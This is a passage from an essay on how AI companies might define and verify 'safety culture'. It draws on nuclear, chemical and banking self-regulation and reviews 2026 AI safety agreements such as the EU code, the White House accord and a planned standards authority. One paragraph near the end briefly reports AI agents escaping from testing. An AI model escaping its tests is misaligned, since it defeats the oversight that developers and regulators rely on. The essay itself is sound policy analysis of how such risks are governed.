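Many observers think the companies had different motives. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, analysts connect the warnings with the American elections in November and with both companies' planned share sales. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook predicts that the biggest companies will present themselves as the safest investment and cite safety as the reason for building a "moat" around their business. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's testing centre for AI, notes that the companies are choosing their own evaluators and not asking for more oversight by that centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thinks the talk uses up public pressure that could have produced effective action.

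The companies responded that their conduct was consistent. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to its pause in training. Neither answer rules out a commercial motive, but mixed motives are a weak objection to a delay that actually happens.

The timing of particular steps supports the sceptics less than they might expect. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to attract buyers for the shares it had just sold. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were mounting. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. Records of staffing, tests and delays are better evidence because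 they show what a company did, whatever its executives hoped to gain.

Jensen Huang objects to the whole discussion for another reason. Ingham's (2026) *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* reports that he believes market forces can manage the risks of AI and that existing law is sufficient if the authorities apply it. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he argues that a company whose experiments escape already faces civil and perhaps criminal liability, and that it should close if it truly cannot contain them. He also says that AI companies are free not to launch an unsafe product, so they cannot blame competition for their choices.

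Huang's point about choice is a good one, and the delays of 2026 support it, since companies made them without a waiver or a new law. In the game, liability works as a penalty, and it might be large enough to make complying worthwhile. But it depends on a victim who can identify the culprit, prove the harm and wait for a court. Hugging Face could have done that, but thousands of people with a small loss each probably could not. After a catastrophe, the damages might exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of paying them would be weakest for the worst accidents. Huang also has a financial interest here, since a slower industry would buy his company's chips more slowly.

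Amodei argues that voluntary restraint does not bind companies that refuse to cooperate, so he wants regulation to cover every leading American developer. His November proposals would require companies to test their most advanced models before using them internally and before selling them, and would let regulators block a training run. Huang, by contrast, would leave careless companies to the courts after they have done damage.

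## How other industries agreed on a definition

Reactor operators, chemical companies and banks have all agreed on standards of conduct with other firms whose mistakes could hurt them. Only some of these agreements clearly changed how people worked. The wording mattered less than who inspected the members and what happened to those that did badly.

### American reactor operators after Three Mile Island

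In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators took about 20 minutes to notice and stop the leak. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had told the operators there about the Ohio incident. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set its own safety standards and check that plants met them. In December 1979 the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

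Nuclear companies agreed on a definition because they feared one another's mistakes. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, uses the same image in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* (2026). He explains that the industry was only as viable as its worst performer, so each company had an interest in policing the rest.

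INPO's staff wrote the standards with help from the plants' own experts. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many plants employed people trained in the same navy. These people already had similar ideas about how a careful operator behaves, which probably made the standards easier to draft. AI companies recruit from universities and start-ups, so they would have to develop more of these shared ideas themselves.

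About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with the standards. INPO then scores the site from 1, the best, to 4, for significant operational problems. It does not publish the scores, and it usually removes a plant's name before passing on the lessons, but chief executives hear how their plants compare. Rees described annual meetings where INPO's president discussed performance in front of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face people whose businesses he was endangering.

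A poor rating could cost operators money as well as embarrass them. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the operators' mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered their ratings when it set premiums. Because the operators own the insurer, careful members pay for the accidents of careless ones, which gives the insurer a strong reason to care about the ratings.

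The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far this pressure could go. INPO criticised the plant privately for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company in a blunt letter that its management still had not changed enough, and its two most senior executives soon left. The letter worked, but the NRC had already closed the plant by then.

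INPO can also take a problem to the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that it had done so twice by the late 1990s, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO may have made so few disclosures in nearly 20 years because it seldom needed to make the threat explicit, or because it was reluctant to expose the companies that paid for it. Its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

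American reactors ran better afterwards. They generated about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s, while unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. Victor credits INPO with making the industry safer and more profitable. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s experienced companies began buying plants from weaker ones. Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

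Davis-Besse also shows what inspectors can miss. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant. Both organisations gave safety culture more attention after this inspection failure, and part of the nuclear industry's present vocabulary comes from that response.

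### Operators in many countries after Chernobyl

Reactor operators outside the United States had even less in common. They worked on both sides of the Cold War, and no regulator had authority over all of them. After Chernobyl, they wanted to learn from one another's accidents, so in May 1989 about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's largest electricity company, hosted the meeting with the Soviet minister for atomic energy.

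WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, so that members could work mainly through an organisation they already trusted. They began with activities that were easy to accept, such as exchanging information about incidents and collecting performance figures. In 1992 a team from other members carried out the first peer review, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Reviews became a regular programme in 1993 but were voluntary until 2006. By 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one.

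AI companies could follow the same order, sharing incident reports first and adding inspections as trust grows. But WANO took 17 years after its foundation to make reviews compulsory, which may be too slow for AI. Nuclear operators could wait that long because a reactor may run for 40 years or more with much the same design. An AI company that waited as long would be inspecting systems that few people foresaw when it signed the agreement.

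WANO checks its members much as INPO does. Visiting engineers compare a plant with the association's written objectives and report to the plant's managers in confidence. Managers have a reason to speak frankly because what they admit will not be made public. If a plant performs badly, WANO can offer help and apply pressure through the other members. Only a national regulator can shut a reactor, and some regulators are much stronger than others.

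The tsunami of March 2011 exposed weaknesses in this arrangement. It flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, cut off the power that cooled the reactors and led to three meltdowns. Critics pointed out that WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and paid too little attention to how operators would cope with a severe one. The secrecy that encouraged frank reviews also kept the public from learning whether a visiting team had ever warned the plant's owner, Tepco, about flooding.

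WANO responded with 12 projects. It extended its reviews to emergency planning, severe accidents and some aspects of design, and decided to visit plants every four years instead of every six. It kept its reports confidential. I think AI companies would struggle to defend doing the same. The public accepted some secrecy at nuclear plants partly because a regulator also inspected them, and in many places no regulator would inspect an AI company.

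### One definition for reactors and hospitals

The NRC negotiated a definition of safety culture rather than writing one by itself for everyone it licensed, because the text had to suit hospitals as well as reactors. NRC staff began the work in 2008 with help from, among others, the Agreement States, which license many users of radioactive materials in the NRC's place.

NRC staff published a draft in November 2009 and held the first of three public workshops the following February. According to the NRC, panellists from a broad range of interested groups were there to agree on a common definition and a short list of traits, while others could comment on the draft. Regulators do not usually do this with a text they have already published. Before the wording became official, a hospital physicist, for example, could object to terms that made sense only in a control room.

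The workshop produced eight traits. INPO then compared them with the results of its staff survey, which researchers later checked against the performance of 63 nuclear sites. The answers broadly matched the traits, and after further discussion the commission added a ninth, questioning attitude. The commission published a revised draft in September 2010 and approved the final statement in March 2011. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, credited the early involvement of groups ranging from licensees to public interest organisations, according to The Day's *NRC issues safety culture policy*.

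It therefore took about three years to agree on one sentence and nine short traits, and longer to agree on what the traits meant in daily work. NRC staff and the nuclear power industry held four more workshops between December 2011 and January 2013 and produced a "suggested common language", which the NRC explicitly called informational and not a statement of policy. The detailed text covered power reactors, so the drafters no longer needed wording that hospitals would accept.

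The panellists also had less to lose than AI companies would, because the commission could not enforce its statement. People may agree more readily on a text that nobody will use against them. The process is good evidence that very different organisations can agree on shared wording, but it does not show that they would have accepted the same wording as an enforceable standard.

The NRC also had the advantage that every participant already had to deal with it, so they had a reason to attend and a good idea who would publish the result. AI companies have no such host and would have to find one that none of them controls. If one company invites its rivals to discuss its own draft, they are likely to suspect that it has already chosen the definition that suits it best.

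### Authorities that adopted a common text

Regulators have sometimes shared a definition without merging their powers. In 2010, a blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. In 2014, three Canadian regulators that together oversaw pipelines and offshore drilling published a joint statement on safety culture. They then worked with similar American agencies in the North American Regulators Working Group on Safety Culture.

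The Canadian statement defined safety culture as the attitudes, values, norms and beliefs that a group shares about risk and safety. It listed four defences: committed leadership, vigilance, empowerment and accountability, and resilience. It also listed four threats: production pressure, complacency, the normalisation of deviance, and tolerance of inadequate systems and resources.

A definition is more useful if it also lists threats to safety culture. A company can easily claim that its staff are vigilant, but few people would believe an AI company that claimed to face no pressure to release products. It would have to explain how it handles that pressure.

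Each regulator kept its own laws and inspectors, so none had to give up power to use the shared text. A company that drills or runs pipelines in both countries could prepare for its regulators in one vocabulary. But a shared vocabulary does not ensure equal treatment, because two inspectors can agree on what complacency means even if one has no authority to act when she finds it.

Nuclear bodies also used different frameworks for safety culture. The IAEA assessed plants against five characteristics, divided into 37 attributes, while INPO and WANO used ten traits. A plant might describe the same habits in different terms depending on which body was visiting. In 2020 the IAEA published *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model*, which it had developed with WANO, INPO and other nuclear organisations, including regulators. Its ten traits are very close to INPO's.

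The model is a non-binding working document. It also reconciles lists that had developed from the same ideas over 30 years, which is much easier than inventing a common list for companies that disagree about what counts as harm. Still, the organisation backed by more countries largely accepted a structure that operators had already tested. If AI companies produced a workable definition early, governments might later borrow it. That possibility gives those companies a reason to start and smaller rivals a reason to insist on a say.

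### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the rest of the chemical industry as well as Union Carbide. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant tended to distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who compared American trade associations, observes that industries have tended to adopt codes when the public thinks they cannot be trusted or lack self-control.

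The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 180 companies, started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and relations with people living nearby. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no targets for the results. For instance, a member had to work on reducing waste but could choose by how much, and might comply by using less paper in its offices.

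Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. The association did not require an outside check. It could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it expelled nobody for that reason. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law may have partly limited the association's choices, since it restricts how far rival companies can punish one another.

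King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 in the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample contained 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers gave each of 246 chemicals a weight based on the size of spill that the law required companies to report:

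weight = 1 / reportable quantity in pounds

Each pound emitted counted as 1 if the limit was one pound, as for the most toxic chemicals, and as 1/5,000 if the limit was 5,000 pounds. For each industry and year, King and Lenox then estimated how much a factory of a given size would emit. A factory that emitted more than expected had a poor relative score. They combined the scores of all the factories each company owned, which let them test whether members improved faster than comparable companies outside the programme.

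In the main analysis, members of Responsible Care improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they warned against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. Some may have joined because they needed help, and others because membership made it harder for outsiders to tell them apart from cleaner companies.

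The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members began cutting their emissions faster after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace. An association could still easily have presented the industry-wide fall as proof of success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards companies outside it. Similarly, if incidents become rarer across the AI industry, companies that signed a definition will want to take the credit, and outsiders will need to see whether companies that didn't sign improved just as fast.

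The study's models explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved, and members may have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also measured routine pollution, not the kind of disaster that led to the programme. In 2013, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran reported, using data from 1988 to 2001, that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than two thirds. In a separate study published the same year, they found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme.

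These seemingly contradictory results may both hold because a company often pays for an accident itself, through damaged equipment and lost production, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people living downwind. A voluntary code may work best where it helps members do something already in their interest. If so, a code for AI developers would be more likely to prevent the theft of models, which hurts the developer, than harm to bystanders such as Hugging Face.

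Terry Yosie, who spoke for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the industry association had replaced its codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He recommends outside checks and a threat from campaigners or the government to discipline members.

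A certificate for a management system still mainly shows that a company has suitable procedures. Responsible Care also spread to many other countries, where its content varied. In some, according to *Voluntary Codes*, companies could belong to the national chemical association without joining the programme. A definition of safety culture for AI could likewise be adopted internationally but mean something different in each country.

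### British banks after the financial crisis

Banks are in some ways a closer match for AI companies than power plants are, because they too compete with each other for customers and staff. In November 2013, after the financial crisis and a parliamentary inquiry into banking standards, the chairs of Britain's seven largest banks and building societies asked Sir Richard Lambert, a former head of the country's main business lobby, how they could raise standards of behaviour. He recommended an independent body, which opened in April 2015 as the Banking Standards Board and was later renamed the Financial Services Culture Board (*The FSCB has now closed*). Members joined voluntarily and funded it, but people from outside banking always had a majority on its board.

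The new body chose nine characteristics that it expected to lead to good outcomes for customers and society: honesty, respect, openness, accountability, competence, reliability, responsiveness, resilience and shared purpose. It did not try to prescribe one ideal culture. Each year it surveyed employees of the member firms and supplemented the survey with focus groups, interviews and questions for directors. It reported each firm's results to that firm's board and published only sector-wide figures.

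The Financial Services Culture Board's survey is the best example of competitors measuring culture together. Between 2016 and 2022 it received about 380,000 responses from 47 organisations, with 20 to 30 firms taking part in a typical year. Because everyone answered the same questions, a bank could see where it stood among its rivals without learning any one rival's score. Pooling the data also let analysts study groups of employees that were too small within a single firm to examine without revealing who they were.

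In the findings from 2018 and 2019, about a quarter of the employees who had wanted to raise a concern in the previous year had not done so, mainly because they feared it would count against them or thought nothing would happen. Among those who did speak up, about four in ten felt that nobody had listened or taken them seriously. An AI company that responds to such results by advertising its reporting line will help only those who had kept quiet, and it may disappoint more people if managers still ignore the reports.

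Answers about leaders improved most. In 2016, 62 per cent of employees agreed that senior leaders meant what they said, and by 2022, 73 per cent did. The share who agreed that leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 to 68 per cent. Over the same years a new law, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, made named executives personally accountable for parts of their business, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the survey. Scores for how firms treated customers barely changed after 2017, although customers were a main reason for creating the body.

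The board's early analysis linked better survey scores with fewer customer complaints and lower risk to a firm's financial soundness, and preliminary work with the Bank of England suggested the same. But there were few firms, and comparable data on outcomes was easier to find for the larger ones. A survey of AI companies would have both problems.

Members seem to have found the comparisons useful. Beunza and Rahanjam (2023), in *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation*, interviewed 15 people connected with the board, including employees, directors and executives at member firms. One executive described checking which quarter of the firms their bank was in, then sending human resources staff to ask why a division had scored badly for honesty. At another firm, the directors left out a whole part of the bank when they described its culture. After the board pointed this out, the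 directors agreed that they had work to do.

The study is favourable, but the board arranged the interviews, and the researchers had little time and called their conclusions only indicative. They did not interview people at banks that had refused to join. Those people might have explained why a firm would pay to learn that its staff were afraid to speak up.

In January 2023 the Financial Services Culture Board announced that it would close. It was solvent but not confident that its income would last the whole year, and it wrote that "the job is far from done". It did not say which members, if any, had left. Beunza and Rahanjam connect the closure with earlier cycles in which financial rules tightened after a crisis and loosened later. By 2023 many of the directors who had dealt with the crisis had retired, and a bank that stopped paying for the survey faced no penalty.

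Another voluntary British body, the Lending Standards Board, shows how departures can spread. The board oversaw standards for lending to customers, including small businesses. Santander, HSBC and Lloyds gave up their membership in 2024, according to Sky News' *Bank exodus sparks row with UK lending standards body* (2024). When the board later decided to close, its chair, Ken Scott, said in Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure* that smaller firms had valued membership but found it harder to justify once the big banks had gone. If OpenAI or Google left an AI agreement, a smaller company that stayed would also have to justify its membership to its investors.

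### The conditions that mattered

The table compares the four organisations that tried to change their members' conduct. It omits the NRC's workshops and the regulators' shared texts because their main purpose was to agree on wording. The column on Responsible Care describes its first decade, before certification.

| Condition | INPO | WANO | Responsible Care | British banking board | AI companies in late 2026 |
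|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident damages the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Few members | Yes | No, about 130 today | No, about 180 | Yes, 20 to 30 in a typical year | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Inspection from outside the company | Yes | Yes, compulsory since 2006 | No | No, but an outside body ran the survey | Only by invitation |
| A penalty for falling short | Yes, through peers, insurance and the regulator | Mostly pressure from peers | Expulsion, which it never used | No | Not in their voluntary agreements |
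| A regulator in reserve | Yes | Yes, but strength varies by country | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | Yes, but it did not enforce membership | Partly in Europe, weak in the United States |

INPO is the only one of the four that met every condition, and the evidence that it worked is the strongest. Four cases cannot show which condition mattered most, especially as researchers can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. But King and Lenox reached a similar view when they compared INPO with Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, less competition among them and a powerful regulator in the background, which they call, in Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge the members.

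### Whether AI companies are hostages of one another

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science, October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies now share the nuclear operators' problem and increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. If one company is reckless, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without enough safeguards, others may take that as permission. Bhardwaj thinks government regulation remains essential, but he finds it more urgent to ask whether the companies can act by themselves before they lose public trust and face legal consequences. He proposes the nuclear industry as a blueprint.

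Reactor operators depended on one another's reputations, so each had a reason to help the worst plant improve. American electricity companies mostly had their own territories in 1979, and state authorities set their prices, so a company could usually lend its best engineer to a struggling plant 500 miles away without helping a competitor take its customers. AI companies also depend on one another's reputations, but they fear losing a race, which gives each of them a reason to copy whoever is moving fastest.

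An AI company may even gain from a rival's trouble. When US government restrictions took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, worried customers contacted Cohere. This wasn't an accident, but it shows that some customers distinguish between AI companies. The public may stop doing so after a serious accident, but until then reputation is a weaker reason to cooperate than it was for INPO's founders.

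The small number of leading developers is more promising. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), Victor suggests that a few large companies working in the United States could form a consortium covering most of the market for the most advanced models, then expand it. This would be quicker than waiting for everybody, but the first members would write rules for companies that had no part in the discussion, which Cohere already complains about.

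AI companies would find INPO's inspections difficult to copy. INPO's teams are good because they include people who run similar plants. Victor acknowledges that AI companies have few people to spare and would worry about visitors taking trade secrets. He thinks enough senior engineers care about safety to staff a peer review body if it pays them well. He also finds that Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble INPO's inspectors but lack the necessary independence. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different model, based on a self-regulatory body in finance.

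AI companies mostly face no penalties for breaking their safety commitments. The six American companies that signed the White House accord in September promised internal controls and outside audits, but Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, a commentary hostile to the accord, that it has no effective means of enforcement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and chemical executives had roughly the same kind of commitment in 1989. An insurer owned by the AI companies might be able to penalise those that break their promises, but they have nothing equivalent to the operators' mutual insurer.

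Victor considers the government's weakness perhaps the biggest problem. Firms in other industries have policed themselves partly because they expected something worse from regulators if they didn't, and he thinks the American government can no longer make that threat credible. The European Union has more legal power over companies that sell there. But INPO could pass its findings to a regulator that could close a plant, and no AI body can turn to a regulator with comparable power everywhere its members work.

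The nuclear industry also had an accident that everyone in it recognised as a warning. Victor doubts that any escape by an AI agent so far has been serious enough to produce a real system of self-regulation. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on an essay in Foreign Affairs, makes a similar point about public support. The agents' escapes from testing worried officials in Washington, but their effects are unclear to most people and they have not caused large-scale damage. The essay is about nuclear weapons, and comparing AI to them has further problems. For example, inspectors can count and track nuclear material, but anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it.

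That difference matters less for power plants than for bombs, but it still limits what AI companies can borrow from INPO. A reactor will be in the same place when an inspector returns after two years, but an AI company may by then have replaced the model, moved the work to another data centre and released a version that thousands of outsiders have modified. Inspectors could track the company's habits more easily than its models, since the way managers respond to a worried engineer may stay the same from one model to the next.

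## Ways to adopt and check a definition in AI today

AI companies could add a definition of safety culture to an agreement they already have. By early December 2026, leading developers had signed or helped to write four texts on safety, and three of these developers were planning a self-regulatory body. These arrangements differ most in who checks the companies and what happens to a company that falls short.

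| Agreement | Main companies taking part | Notable absentees | Culture in the text | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI; xAI for safety only | Meta, Nvidia, the large Chinese developers | Yes, in Measure 8.3 | The EU's AI Office | Orders and fines under the AI Act |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta and many open-weight developers, at first | Not in the reported plan | Certified auditors, perhaps its own staff | Undecided |
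| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, all foreign developers | Not in the reported terms | An auditor hired by each company | Nothing announced |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and six others | Google, Meta | Not in the reported terms | Independent testers, to some extent | Unclear |
| Dumfries House principles, December 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Press reports mention neither Meta nor xAI | Only accountability | Nobody | Nothing |

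### The European code

Only the European code is backed by a law, the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3 on "healthy risk culture". The company must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

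A company that refuses still has to obey the Act, and the European Commission says that proving compliance by other means takes more paperwork and gives the company less legal certainty. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

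These powers enforce the duties in the Act, which don't include having a good culture. If a survey found that half of a company's safety staff were afraid to speak up, the Commission could hardly fine the company for that alone. But it could treat the result as a reason to examine the company's risk assessments more closely, since the frightened staff may have written them.

The signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the code consistently. It could publish a shared interpretation of Measure 8.3, stating for example which questions a staff survey must include and which staff it must cover. That would be the quickest way to get a shared definition with some legal weight, because the rival companies already meet there under a public authority. But Meta and the Chinese developers would not help write the interpretation, and it could not add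 duties beyond those in the Act.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it.

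李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* summarises a reported plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a safety organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The planners had not decided whether its own staff would test models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this, but some of the planners think it has too few resources.

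A definition of safety culture would fit easily under two of those functions. If the authority certifies auditors, it could require them to know how to interview staff as well as how to test software. A company that has promised to protect people who raise concerns also needs somebody to specify what that protection involves, such as how soon a manager must answer.

The planned AI authority would be weaker than FINRA, however. American law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to join FINRA, and the government's securities regulator approves FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business. Developers would not have to join the AI authority, and one that left could keep selling its models. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight,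 and that reports have not specified any enforcement powers.

The federal version stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, 李 reports. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did anything more. Zuckerberg has also rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, although the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough.

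The choice of leaders will show how independent the authority is meant to be. People discussed for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that they had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but METR might itself want to be certified as an auditor, and Christiano would be helping to set standards for a company connected with the foundation. The British banking board dealt with such conflicts of interest by always having a majority of outsiders.

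Funding is another difficulty. Hassabis wrote that it would need to be "substantial" and would probably come mostly from the industry. If three companies each paid a third of the budget, any one of them could cripple the authority by leaving. Members could protect it by paying several years' fees in advance.

### The White House accord

The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is two pages long. Under its terms, as Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company should have four layers of control:

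1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

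Like the nuclear lists, the four layers include a duty to fix problems and the involvement of senior people. They do not cover whether an engineer can object, stop a test or report a mistake without punishment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the report is right, it is the kind of evidence about OpenAI's culture that METR's figures on the attack could not supply. The omission from the four layers matters because an auditor hired to assess controls might never ask about such a warning.

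The accord had no deadlines for two months. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted some, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

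The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. If each company then writes its own standards, the six companies will be audited against six different texts, and a good result will mean only that a company followed its own rules. The companies could avoid this with little effort by putting the same few clauses on raising concerns and stopping work into all six sets of standards. They have already agreed to meet regularly to set common standards and best practices, and these meetings include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not helping to plan the standards authority.

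In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), an article based on Semafor's reporting, Faisal points out further gaps. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year but have no deadline for finishing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that their controls should monitor. A company that misses a date faces no clear penalty. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress cannot agree on any. Duball also quotes Zuckerberg as saying the accord "is a start". The first real test will be whether the companies publish any of their auditors' findings.

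### The Paris call and the Dumfries House principles

The governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, together with ten developers, according to BetaKit. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, disclose the capabilities and risks of their most advanced models, follow common technical standards, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong.

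Cohere's signature is the most interesting because the company has complained about the big American laboratories and its 2025 policy set no halting conditions. It has now committed to shut down systems in some circumstances, in a text that governments helped to sponsor. This suggests that smaller companies may object less to the firmer clauses of a shared definition than to who proposes them.

The promise of early warnings is the part closest to safety culture, because a company can warn others only if its own staff report trouble promptly. The signatories could agree on a form for reporting near misses and start using it before they settle anything else. But BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the call will be enforced, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed.

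The Dumfries House principles are broader and weaker. King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that arranges international discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording. The principles came out on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten. They include prudence in developing the most advanced models, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Others concern work, education and the environment. Each also has practical implications, such as a right to appeal to a human being about the most serious decisions.

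None of the ten principles describes how an AI company should treat its own staff. The closest is a line quoted by The National, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Someone drafting a definition could build on that, because a company that ignores its engineers' warnings will struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to turn the principles into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

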